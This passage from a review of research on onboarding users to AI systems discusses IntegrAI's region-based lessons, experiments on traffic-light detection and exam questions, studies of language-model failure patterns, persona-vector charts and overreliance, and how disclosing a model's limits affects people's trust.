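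The agreement rule can rule out advice that would improve accuracy. If the person and the AI are both right on 70% of cases in a region, only the AI is right on 25% and only the person is right on 5%, then always using the AI's answer gives 95% accuracy, against 75% for the person alone. But because ties count as "ignore", "use the AI" is the best action in only 25% of cases, so the region fails an 80% agreement rule for that advice.

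The search works better on some data than on others. The researchers tested it with simulated people and AIs whose strong and weak regions they knew. The regions it found matched the true ones barely better than chance on the road photographs, and the match was better but still weak on exam questions. A user can still benefit from a region that is only roughly right. In another test on the road photographs, following the advice for ten regions perfectly cut a simulated person's error rate from 20% to 17.8%.

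### Putting a region into words

A region is defined only by a centre, a radius and some weights, which a driver can't use. IntegrAI therefore gives a language model captions of 15 cases from inside the region and five from outside, and prompts it for a short description that separates them. It then looks for counterexamples by finding the case outside the region that best fits the description and the case inside that fits it worst. It adds both to the lists and prompts the model for a new description.

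The researchers illustrate this with photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned highways, night and the weather, but not the lack of cars, because captions list what is in a picture and not what is missing. The search for counterexamples found a busy city street at night outside the region and a clear highway at night inside it. After two rounds, the description specified an uncongested highway at night in various kinds of weather.

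The language model describes a region better when it also sees examples from outside it. In a test on photographs that all contained one kind of object, the model described a set of apple pictures as "fruit" when it saw only those, and as "apple" when it also saw pictures from outside the set. Extra rounds of counterexamples helped less, improving the descriptions only slightly.

The descriptions people saw in the traffic-light experiment were much worse than the night-highway example. In the study's appendix, one region is described as "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which covers nearly every photograph taken from a car. Others mentioned combinations of pedestrians, cars, lights and signs. Mozannar and colleagues say they used an earlier prompt for the language model, which worked slightly worse than the one they now recommend.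 The night-highway rule, which tells people to ignore the AI, is also an illustration rather than a finding about the model. In a screenshot from the experiment, people were advised to rely on the AI in a region described as mostly highways at night.

Most of these texts don't count as behaviour descriptions by the standards of the earlier sections, because users can't tell which cases the texts cover.

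### The card and the lessons

Training begins with a few practice cases without the AI. The user then sees a *human-AI card*, a one-page summary based on the model card and on what pathologists asked for in *Hello AI*. It lists the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data and what its developers trained it to do. It also gives the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on subgroups where it does unusually well or badly.

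For the traffic-light task, the card said that the AI was 78% accurate and people were 72% accurate. It also gave these figures:

| Photographs | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|
| More than five traffic lights | 90% |
| One to four traffic lights | 62% |
| No traffic lights | 86% |
| No cars | 83% |
| Daytime or overcast | 75% |
| Few pedestrians | 76% |

The largest differences are between photographs with different numbers of traffic lights, but the user can't tell which row applies because her job is to work out whether there are any traffic lights. The figures for daytime and for few pedestrians are within three points of the average, so they are hardly worth her attention.

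The card could have used the same data to tell her that the AI is more reliable when it reports a traffic light than when it doesn't, which she could apply to every photograph. About half the photographs contained a traffic light. If the AI is right on 86% of those without one and 78% of all photographs, it is right on about 70% of those with one. Out of 100 photographs, it will then answer "yes" to 42 and be right about 35 of them, or 83%. It will answer "no" to the other 58 and be right about 43, or 74%.

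After the card come the lessons, one for each region:

1. The user judges a case from the region. She can see the AI's answer and can choose to use it.
2. She learns whether she was right and whether the AI was.
3. She finds out that the case belongs to a larger region. She sees its description, the advice to use or ignore the AI there, the accuracy of people and of the AI in the region, and a gallery of other cases from it.

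At the end, she repeats every lesson whose case she got wrong.

### The traffic-light experiment

The researchers recruited crowd workers to say whether blurred photographs taken from cars contained a traffic light. The AI, a real object-detection model, showed its answer, its confidence and a box around any light it found. Each of the main conditions had 50 people, who judged 20 photographs at a time. The $p$-values compare each condition with the one in which people saw only the card before using the AI, and are corrected for multiple comparisons.

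| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected $p$ | Pressed "use AI" | Seconds per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 0.272 | n/a | n/a |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 0.455 | n/a | 5.4 |
| AI, no lessons | 77.2% | n/a | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| AI after IntegrAI lessons | 82.6% | 0.042 | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| AI after baseline lessons | 80.4% | 0.261 | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| AI after IntegrAI lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 0.268 | 66.5% | 7.6 |
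| AI with recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 0.206 | 21.4% | 8.7 |

People who took the IntegrAI lessons were 5.4 points more accurate than people who used the same AI without lessons, and they were also faster. This is a better result than any in the previous section because the improvement over that baseline is significant. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9 points.

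It is much less clear that people improved because they learned when to trust the AI. The baseline lessons used regions found by Domino and consisted only of the first two steps, so people judged cases and got feedback but never saw a region, a description or any advice. They still scored 3.2 points higher than people without lessons. That difference wasn't significant, but neither was the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lesson, which had a standard error of about 1.9 points. Mozannar and colleagues argue that the lack of a significant gain from the baseline suggests that the regions matter, and not just familiarity with the task. But the results are equally compatible with most of the gain coming from practice with feedback, since someone who has just seen the right answers for ten blurred photographs may have become better at spotting traffic lights.

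The vague descriptions also count against the researchers' interpretation. It is hard to see how anyone could use the AI selectively after being taught to rely on it in "various scenes of city streets and highways". People might have learned from the galleries and accuracy figures instead, or they might have learned one general lesson. At the end, the researchers asked participants how they had decided when to use the AI and had a language model summarise the replies. People who had taken the lessons mostly described using the AI when they were uncertain, particularly when visibility was poor or objects were far away. Some mentioned the type of road or the presence of cars, which sounds more like what the lessons taught. The researchers call this analysis informal, and it can't settle the question.

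Using different regions for the baseline changed two things at once. A clearer test would give one group the full lessons and another the same cases and feedback without the regions.

### The exam-question experiment

The second experiment used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects. The AI, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), gave an answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers chose 14 subjects, including some where the model was especially strong and some where it was especially weak. Participants answered 15 questions in each condition, and those who took lessons took seven. The researchers could not afford to run a baseline version.

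| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected $p$ | Pressed "use AI" | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 72.9% | 0.230 | n/a | n/a |
| Person alone | 52.8% | below 0.001 | n/a | 30.6 |
| AI, no lessons | 75.0% | n/a | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| AI after IntegrAI lessons | 74.4% | 0.792 | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| AI after IntegrAI lessons, with recommendations on screen | 73.7% | 0.747 | 34.5% | 22.9 |
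| AI with recommendations, no lessons | 69.8% | 0.101 | 34.2% | 29.5 |

The lessons had no detectable effect. The estimate is −0.6 points, with an interval of about five points either way, which rules out a benefit as large as the one for traffic lights but not a small one.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people had less to learn because the AI was so much more accurate than they were, and because its explanations often admitted that it couldn't answer. Unclear descriptions are an unlikely cause, since most of the exam regions, such as "Questions related to psychology and neuroscience", are far easier to recognise than those described for the road photographs. People showed no improvement on the exam questions despite the clearer descriptions, but improved significantly on traffic lights with vaguer ones, which is another reason to doubt that the descriptions were responsible for that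 gain. Later researchers have looked more closely at why such training fails with language models.

Neither experiment tests the effect of the human-AI card, because everyone who used the AI saw it. The comparisons measure only what the lessons and recommendations added. The researchers suggest that the card may explain why people without lessons did at least as well as the AI. They did on the exam questions, but on the traffic lights, people who had the card and the AI scored slightly lower than either the AI or people working alone. Measuring the card's effect would require a group that used the AI without seeing the card.

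### Recommendations at the moment of use

IntegrAI can also give its advice while people work. If a new case falls into one of the regions, the screen shows the region's description and a recommendation to rely on the AI or ignore it. This goes further than the descriptions Cabrera and colleagues tested, which gave the AI's accuracy and left people to decide whether to rely on it.

Reminding people of their lessons did not always help. On the traffic lights, people who had taken the lessons were 2.7 points less accurate with the recommendations than without them, and took longer. They also pressed the "use AI" button on two-thirds of the photographs instead of a quarter. Many of them may have begun handing the decision to the AI whenever the screen recommended it. Their accuracy of 79.9% was almost the same as the AI's own 79.0%, so whatever they had learned about its weaknesses was no longer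 helping them much.

For people without lessons, recommendations raised accuracy by 4.2 points on the traffic lights and lowered it by 5.2 points on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues call the drop weakly significant, but its corrected $p$-value of 0.101 misses even a lenient threshold of 0.1. The uncorrected value would be about 0.04, so the drop is worth taking seriously but is not established. MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* reports that recommendations without training made people worse and slower. People were slower on both tasks but less accurate only on the exam questions.

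In the same article, Mozannar suggests that recommendations confuse people and that people dislike being told what to do. Both seem plausible, but neither explains why untrained people did better with recommendations on the traffic lights. The quality of the recommendations might explain it. On the exam questions, people working alone were only 53% accurate, so ignoring the AI would usually help only in subjects where the AI was less accurate than that. The recommendations made people use the AI's answer less often, and their accuracy fell.

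Some of the advice was poor. The researchers' picture of the exam screen shows an easy question about which trait a child could inherit from his father. The AI gives the right answer, a gap between the teeth, with a sensible explanation, but the advice is to ignore it because the AI is often wrong on "various questions on different topics such as algebra, biology, public relations, and statistics". The lessons might have taught people how much weight to give such advice. Without them, people could judge it only by answering the question themselves, which may be why the untrained group took six seconds longer per question.

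A developer who wants to show users recommendations about when to use the AI's answer should first test them on new cases. The recommendations should be shown only if people who followed them exactly would make fewer errors than people already do. Even then, a line such as "right on about 60% of questions like this" is probably safer than "ignore the AI", because it still lets the user notice when a particular answer is obviously correct.

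### The cost of data about people

To teach people to change their habits, a developer first has to measure those habits, which isn't necessary when searching only for the model's errors. For the traffic-light task, Mozannar and colleagues collected answers from 25 people, which gave them 400 photographs with both an unaided human answer and a record of whether someone had used the AI. They then trained two more models on this data to predict what people would have done on all the other photographs, so most of the "human" data used to find the regions was predicted.

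With real human answers for only 400 photographs, a region with 1% of the photographs would contain about four of those answers, and one with 10% would contain about 40. As the earlier section on chance patterns showed, even 25 cases leave a wide margin of error. If the models that fill in the missing data are wrong about how people behave on some kind of photograph, the lesson about it will try to correct a habit that people don't have. Mozannar told MIT News that the amount of data is the biggest limitation of this kind of onboarding.

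The researchers paid crowd workers $3 for 20 photographs, so having them judge 400 cases once with the AI and once without it would cost about $120. If a pathologist needed five minutes for each biopsy, the same 800 judgements would take 67 hours. Even Google's team at first put off extra labelling because of the experts' time it would take. A hospital couldn't save money by using crowd workers or students instead, because their mistakes and habits would differ from those of specialists. A lesson that helps a trainee could teach a specialist to defer to the AI in cases where her own judgement is better.

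The simulations in the 2021 study suggest a way to onboard users with fewer resources. Mozannar and colleagues simulated a person who was more accurate than the AI but relied on it too often, and compared her accuracy after 30 training examples with the best she could have achieved.

| What the algorithm knew about her | Points below the best possible |
|---|---|
| Her accuracy and her prior reliance | 6.4 |
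| Her accuracy only | 6.9 |
| Her prior reliance only | 13.5 |
| No training at all | 16.7 |

Data on her prior reliance on the AI added almost nothing once the algorithm had data on where she was accurate. The accuracy data could also be rough. In the same kind of simulation, errors of up to 25 percentage points in her estimated error rate on each topic made no noticeable difference. Real learners follow what they are taught less reliably than simulated ones, so these figures help set priorities more than they predict results. Still, a hospital that can do only one round of data collection should probably ask its doctors to judge past cases without the AI, and use any remaining time for more cases rather than for recording how they use the AI.

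## Teaching people where language models fail

People who had lessons about the AI did clearly better at finding traffic lights, but not at answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. One possible reason is that a general-purpose language model is harder to learn about than a detector that does only one task.

The traffic-light detector is only given photographs of roads, so its developers can test it on most of the situations it will be used in. People may ask a chatbot about tax, wedding speeches or broken code, and no test set covers everything they may ask. A chatbot's mistakes are also harder to notice. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, presumably because the fake citations looked just like real ones. Many answers are also only partly right. If nine facts in a summary are correct and one is wrong, the user needs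 to know what kind of fact to check, and general advice to use or ignore the AI doesn't help with that.

Partly right answers also make reliance harder to measure. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with overly agreeable chatbots, divides each conversation into short chunks of work and classifies each chunk by whether the chatbot's reply was helpful and what the user did with it. The study can therefore record that someone overrelied in one chunk, by applying faulty code, and correctly ignored bad advice in the next.

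A language model's failures also don't follow human ideas of difficulty. We can safely assume that a colleague who can do calculus can do long division, but the same assumption about a model may be wrong. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) measured how people generalise from a model's answer to one question to its ability on others. When mistakes counted heavily, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. Suppose people trust a weak model with only 20 easy questions, and it gets them all right. A stronger model impresses them, so they give it 80 questions, and it gets 10 wrong. The study is about two years old, but the effect doesn't depend on any particular weakness, so it could well apply to current models.

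Human judgements of difficulty are still of some use. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tested whether language models could predict the results of scientific experiments, models were more accurate on the questions that human experts rated as easier. The models' own ratings were a worse guide. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, although Claude models did improve. Confidence figures helped people as much as group accuracy figures did in the income-prediction experiment, but they may be a weaker substitute for behaviour descriptions with language models.

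### Are there patterns to teach?

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why the exam-question lessons didn't help. The model's errors might be too scattered to form patterns, or the automatic methods might describe the patterns badly. The lessons might also have worked in a way that team accuracy didn't capture.

To decide whether a pattern is worth teaching, the researchers use two measures. Let $G$ be the cases that fit the pattern, $D_w$ all the cases the model gets wrong and $D_c$ all those it gets right. Then

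$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|G\cap D_w|}{|D_w|},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{|G\cap D_w|}{|G\cap D_c|}.$$

Suppose a model makes 300 errors, 40 of them on a set of 100 fraction problems. The pattern "fractions" then has a coverage of 13% (40 of 300 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (40 errors to 60 correct answers). A pattern with low coverage misses most errors, and teaching people one with a low error ratio leads them to distrust many correct answers. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, which means the model gets at least a third of the problems in a pattern wrong.

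They then looked for such groups in two sets of questions that people had already labelled by topic. The first was the maths and health questions in MMLU, the exam questions used in the earlier experiment. The second was MathCAMPS, which has 4,900 school maths problems sorted into 49 skills, such as solving linear equations in one variable.

| Questions | Model | Groups found | Share of all errors |
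|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU maths | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 5, which is every subject | 100% |
| MMLU health | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2 | 36.7% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 5 | 37.6% |
| MathCAMPS | GPT-4o (2024) | 1 | 11.2% |

Three Claude 3 models, also from 2024, had between four and seven such groups on MathCAMPS. These patterns are unlikely to be due to chance, since each skill has about 100 problems on average. But a user who had perfectly learned GPT-4o's one pattern would have had no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors.

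The researchers also excluded one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have skewed the analysis. Unless the zero came from grading errors, that skill was the failure pattern most worth teaching.

A more serious problem is that, unlike IntegrAI's measure of gain, neither measure accounts for the user's own ability. If GPT-3.5 is wrong on a third of the questions in some subject, that subject counts as a failure pattern, but someone who gets only 53% right alone should still use the model's answer. The two simpler measures make more sense when the user has a reliable alternative, such as a calculator.

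The specific weaknesses in the table are probably out of date. On the same school problems, the number of failure groups fell from five for GPT-3.5 to one for GPT-4o, and current models can solve much harder mathematics than either. Their errors may still cluster by topic, but a developer would need to rerun the analysis to find out which topics.

### Can automatic methods find them?

Stringham and colleagues knew the true failure groups, so they could test four ways of finding them. The simplest, Direct, gives GPT-4o all the questions a model got wrong and asks what they have in common. D5 also shows GPT-4o the questions the model got right and asks how the two sets differ. IntegrAI and a method based on "mapper graphs" both describe groups of similar questions, but they form the groups differently.

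Another model, o3-mini, rated how well each method's descriptions matched the true groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Only the best-matching description counted for each true group. o3-mini's ratings of the Direct descriptions agreed closely with a human judge's.

| Method | MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | MathCAMPS, Claude 3 models | MMLU maths | MMLU health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
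| Direct | 3.7 | 3.0 | 2.9–3.9 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| D5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.3–3.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| IntegrAI | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0–3.1 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Mapper graphs | 3.0 | n/a | 3.0–3.7 | 4.5 | 1.7 |

The researchers consider a description that scores 4 detailed enough to teach, whereas one that scores 3 often omits something important and can mislead. For example, IntegrAI described the abstract algebra region as "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which scored 3. Also showing the methods the model's step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, and IntegrAI's best score, with or without it, was 3.25.

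Direct's results look better than they are. Its highest score is on MMLU maths, where every subject was a failure group, so a method that just named the questions' topics would have done well. Direct is also given only errors, like a developer working from users' failure reports, so some of the patterns it finds may be false. The scoring wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only whether a method finds the true patterns.

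Stringham and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions may explain why the exam-question lessons failed. IntegrAI's low scores are consistent with that, although the researchers had set it to look only for the model's errors, not for the cases where people's habits hurt their performance most. Their own user study is evidence against this explanation, because participants still seemed to learn from IntegrAI's original descriptions.

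### What people learned

In the user study, 20 participants saw 20 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and said for each whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, practised with feedback, and repeated the task with the same questions. The right response was "uncertain" for the five questions that matched none of the descriptions.

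Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The average gain was statistically significant ($p = 0.0009$) and large relative to the variation between people. Participants without a graduate-level background in computer science gained 20 points, and the others gained 11. The results for individual subjects are much less even:

| Subject | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
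| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions matching no description | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The third row inflates the apparent benefit. Before training, participants had seen no descriptions, so they could not have known that "uncertain" was the right response to a question that no description covered. Learning this is useful, but it is different from learning when the AI fails. These questions made up a quarter of the test, and the simple average gain over the other 14 subjects is about 10 points.

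In the last three rows, people seem to have applied a lesson too broadly. They had learned that the model did well on sociology and apparently assumed moral scenarios were similar. Before training, they expected it to fail on 16 of the moral questions, but afterwards on only 3. Similarly, a warning about quantitative calculations seems to have put them off using the model for statistics and machine learning. In their 2021 training, Mozannar and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of mistake by showing learners a contrasting example just outside each lesson.

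The study had no control group, and the second test came soon after participants had learned the rules. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited through the researchers' personal network. The researchers had planned to use crowd workers, but in a pilot they trusted only two of six to have understood the task. The study therefore shows that motivated people can apply several of these rules shortly after learning them, but it doesn't show that ordinary users would remember them a week later.

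### Does anticipating errors matter if decisions don't improve?

Stringham and colleagues argue that their measure reveals a benefit that team accuracy missed, but they didn't measure team accuracy. They rely on a comparison with the earlier experiment, in which different people took the lessons and showed no detectable gain. Perhaps the lessons taught both groups when the AI fails, but this knowledge was of little use. Or perhaps the crowd workers in the earlier experiment learned less than the doctoral students.

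Some arithmetic shows how the knowledge could be useless. Take 100 exam questions of which GPT-3.5 gets 73 right. Suppose a trained user foresees 14 of its 27 errors, but also wrongly expects it to fail on 18 of the questions it gets right. She keeps its answer on the other 68 questions, and 55 of those answers are correct. What she does with the 32 questions she has rejected makes all the difference:

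| What she does with the 32 questions | Correct out of 32 | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers them herself, with 53% accuracy | 17 | 72 |
| Looks them up, with 95% accuracy | 30 | 85 |

If she answers them herself, she does slightly worse than someone who always follows the model, but she gains 12 points if she can look them up. Foreseeing an error is therefore useful mainly to people who have a better source or can leave the question unanswered. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how to help users who know they shouldn't rely on the model but can't do the task themselves.

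Her predictions about the model are right on 69 of the 100 questions, but always predicting success would be right on 73. So even a score for predicting failures needs a comparison with that simple strategy, and ideally separate figures for the errors a user foresees and the correct answers she rejects. The question that participants answered also mixed a prediction with a decision, since someone who expects the AI to fail may still use it because they have no better answer.

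The new measure is most useful for diagnosing why training falls short. If people still can't predict failures after training, the lessons need improvement. If they can predict failures but don't make better decisions, they may lack an alternative to the AI, or they may be ignoring what they know, like the learners in 2021 who wrote accurate rules and didn't follow them. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both predictions and decisions in the same people. Until a study does this, an improvement in predicting failures is weak grounds for requiring users to take training.

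### Predicting the behaviour of a chatbot you design

Users can also shape a chatbot's behaviour by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) tested how well people predict the results. They asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional support companion running on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Before chatting with it, participants predicted where it would fall on eight scales, such as unempathetic to empathetic and sycophantic to honest.

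After making their predictions, 42 participants saw a circular chart of the chatbot's likely traits, and the other 38 did not. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat and could revise the prompt.

The chart was based on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. To find a direction for empathy, for example, the researchers had the model answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and then under instructions to be detached. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a "persona vector" $\mathbf b$. If $\mathbf a$ is the model's activations at the end of a participant's prompt, the score is

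$$s=\frac{\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b}{\lVert\mathbf b\rVert},$$

which measures how far the prompt pushes the model in the empathetic direction.

Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that could be analysed. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic and serious. Some of this may be wishful thinking, but their predictions correlated with the scores on every trait, so they had some idea which prompts would produce more of a given trait.

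It is harder to say whether they misjudged the amount, because the researchers had scaled the scores against the most extreme prompts they could generate. A participant who rated her chatbot's empathy as 8 out of 10 had no such standard in mind. The scores are also forecasts, not records of how the chatbots behaved in conversation. Karny and colleagues checked them on prompts written to express each trait to a specified degree. The specified degree explained 73–90% of the variation in scores for five traits, including empathy. It explained under 60% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, so the chart was least dependable on some of the traits that matter most for safety.

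The chart changed very little. People who saw it revised their prompts about as often as the others, ended up with similar chatbots and were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Still, they rated it 6 out of 7 for helpfulness. They also reported more trust in the chatbot at the end than the others did, averaging 5.6 out of 7 against 5.1 ($p = 0.042$). But the rise in trust over the session did not differ significantly between the groups, and final trust was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance, so the difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real, it is a little worrying, because there was no sign that the extra trust was better founded.

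The experiment could not show whether the chart made people's predictions more accurate, because they predicted the traits only once, before seeing it. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a similar chart that tracked changes in a chatbot's behaviour during a conversation. Participants who had the chart also received a guided introduction to reading it, so the benefit may depend on that introduction as well as the chart. The scores for a small Llama model probably don't carry over to current models, and a developer would have to compute and check new vectors for each model.

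### Signs of overreliance in conversation

Since few chatbot conversations end in an answer that is simply right or wrong, researchers have also looked at how people work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used GPT-4, a model from 2023. The researchers had instructed it to give particular wrong answers and defend them if challenged. Participants had 15 minutes for each task:

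- They ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, on the moon or in a desert. GPT-4 gave a wrong ranking.
- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. GPT-4 introduced 11 errors.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen. GPT-4 supplied 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

For the article and the trip, the researchers measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final work. For the rankings, they measured how much worse the participant did with GPT-4 than without it. They then used an algorithm to group similar stretches of activity and looked for groups that were associated with high or low overreliance.

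When planning the trip, people who relied too much on GPT-4 pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited it. Those with low overreliance pasted one to three times and often revised what they had pasted. They were also more likely to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. When ranking items, they typically read GPT-4's answer once and worked through the list themselves, while overreliant users went back to the answer for each item.

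Nine people hesitated over GPT-4's ranking and wrote follow-up questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", yet were still among those who relied on it too much. One said they had explained their disagreement to GPT-4 and "it convinced me". Asking a chatbot to justify its answer can feel like checking it, but if the chatbot gives reasons for a wrong answer, the user may become more confident in that answer.

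These patterns suggest overreliance but don't prove it. Anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error will have that error in her work unless she removes it, so part of the link between pasting and errors is automatic. Liu and colleagues note that time pressure or low motivation could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a detector. Because they planted the errors, the results don't depend on GPT-4's own weaknesses. But a current model might back down more readily when challenged. That would make follow-up questions safer in some cases, but the model would also abandon some correct answers.

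Unlike failure patterns, habits such as reading the task first and checking facts elsewhere don't become outdated when the model changes, which is an advantage for onboarding. But nobody in this study was taught these habits, so it can't show that teaching them would reduce errors.

### Onboarding to chatbots, coding assistants and agents

Chatbot users already have beliefs about what to check. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 68% said they always verified factual content and 52% said they always verified numbers. Many gave mathematical errors and invented references as reasons. By IntegrAI's logic, a lesson that chatbots make arithmetic mistakes would do little for people who already check every number. Users might benefit more from learning which of their checks are no longer needed, but teaching them this requires recent test results for the model they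 use.

Reminders can also have unexpected effects on checking. While the warning labels tested by Elangovan and colleagues were active, participants reported verifying replies less often than before, although most later said they verified more when using chatbots without the labels. They may have relied on the tool to do some of the checking. Of the 45 participants, 32 mentioned asking more follow-up questions while using it, and only 19 mentioned consulting other sources. The experience of the nine people who questioned GPT-4 suggests that consulting other sources is the habit to teach.

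Training for users of coding assistants has so far focused on getting better output. *Prompt Coach* (2026) tested an AI tutor that teaches developers to write clearer requests for code. After a session of up to an hour, 15 professional developers at one organisation wrote significantly better prompts. The researchers left the quality of the resulting code for later work, and writing better prompts doesn't by itself make developers more likely to notice faulty suggestions. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), students' trust in GitHub Copilot rose on average as they used it, partly because they saw it produce correct code. The researchers recommend also giving students challenging tasks so that they see where it performs poorly.

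Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking a trip, are even harder to supervise. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports a study of 31 novices using two such systems, who often misunderstood what the agent could do and trusted it too early. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve step after step stop paying attention to what they approve. The agent's own confidence is a poor guide. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks.

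A behaviour description for an agent should cover how reliably it completes whole tasks as well as single steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, the chance that it completes 30 steps without a mistake is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. A user who heard only the 98% figure would greatly overestimate how often the agent completes a task of that length without a mistake.

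Ways of conveying this to users are still largely untested. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) lists communicating an agent's abilities among the problems that need more research. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) suggests keeping a summary of what the agent has achieved always visible and updating it as the agent works. Its participants were employees of a large technology firm who had used agents before, and they only checked work already finished by Magentic-UI, the only agent tested. A first-time user deciding whether to let an agent spend her money needs different help, starting with guidance on which approvals deserve her full attention.

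## What users believe after being told a model's limits

Suppose someone photographs a mole and an app tells her it is probably harmless. How much she believes the app depends partly on her attitude to automation before she opened it, partly on what its onboarding said, and partly on what she has seen it do since. Disclosing the model's limits during onboarding directly changes only the second of these. To find out how much that matters, researchers can measure people's attitudes beforehand, then randomly assign both the onboarding they receive and the cases they see.

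### Five ways to introduce a skin-lesion classifier

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses in advance, then asked 418 lay people in the UK to each rate an AI's judgements of 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, participants saw the image, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that had most influenced the output.

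All participants learned how accurate the AI was overall and how to check a mole for signs of melanoma. The rest of the onboarding came in five versions. After each case, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers combined the trust and trustworthiness ratings because they were almost identical. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical models.

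| What the onboarding added | Trust | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No example predictions | 67 | 69 |
| Two predictions the AI was confident about | 70 | 70 |
| Two predictions it was unconfident about | 71 | 73 |
| One of each | 71 | 72 |
| One of each, plus the effect of small distortions | 73 | 75 |

The last version showed people that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's scores, even though the lesion was the same. People who learned of this limitation trusted the AI's predictions 6.3 points more than people who saw no examples, and rated its accuracy 5.9 points higher. Both differences were significant, at about half a standard deviation each, and shrank only slightly when the researchers adjusted for participants' prior attitudes and knowledge.

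Comparing the last group with the no-examples group doesn't isolate the effect of the limitation, because the last group also saw two example predictions. A fairer comparison is with people who saw the same mix of examples without the distortions, where the gaps are only about 2 points for trust and 3 for estimated accuracy, and neither is significant. Every group that saw examples also gave higher ratings than the group that saw none. People may trust a system more when they know more about it, even if some of it is unflattering.

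Another possible reason is that the warning made ordinary images seem safer. Cabrera and colleagues suspected that their behaviour descriptions had a similar effect on cases that no description covered. Someone who has learned that the skin classifier struggles with blurred photographs may worry less about a sharp one. Ventura and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

Prior attitudes mattered most when people rated the system as a whole. On a 30-item trust questionnaire after the task, people who scored one point higher on a five-point measure of general trust in automation gave ratings about 9 points higher out of 100. In the case-by-case trust ratings, the same difference was associated with an increase of about 3 points. Questionnaire ratings differed between the onboarding versions, but not once the researchers accounted for prior attitudes.

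### Whether the extra trust was justified

More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the AI too little before. Ventura and colleagues therefore measured how far each person's ratings were from six benchmarks of the AI's performance, including its overall accuracy and its accuracy on the cases that person saw. The limitation group and the no-examples group differed significantly on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The limitation version had the most consistent effect on calibration, but it had no effect on the questionnaire once the analysis included prior attitudes.

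The article doesn't report which of the two groups was closer to the benchmarks. By one benchmark, the AI's accuracy on the cases people had seen, trust needed little correction. Average trust in all five groups was statistically indistinguishable from that accuracy, though the researchers warn that the match could be a coincidence.

The cases themselves appeared to matter much more than the onboarding. Ventura and colleagues used five sets of 15, each containing correct predictions, missed melanomas and false alarms, along with cases where the scores and the map pointed in different directions. They calculated how much of the variation between people was explained by the set of cases, and how much more was explained by adding the onboarding version:

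| Measure | Set of cases | Added by onboarding |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Estimated accuracy | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Distance of trust rating from benchmarks | 30.6% | 3.2% |
| Distance of estimated accuracy from benchmarks | 33.1% | 3.1% |

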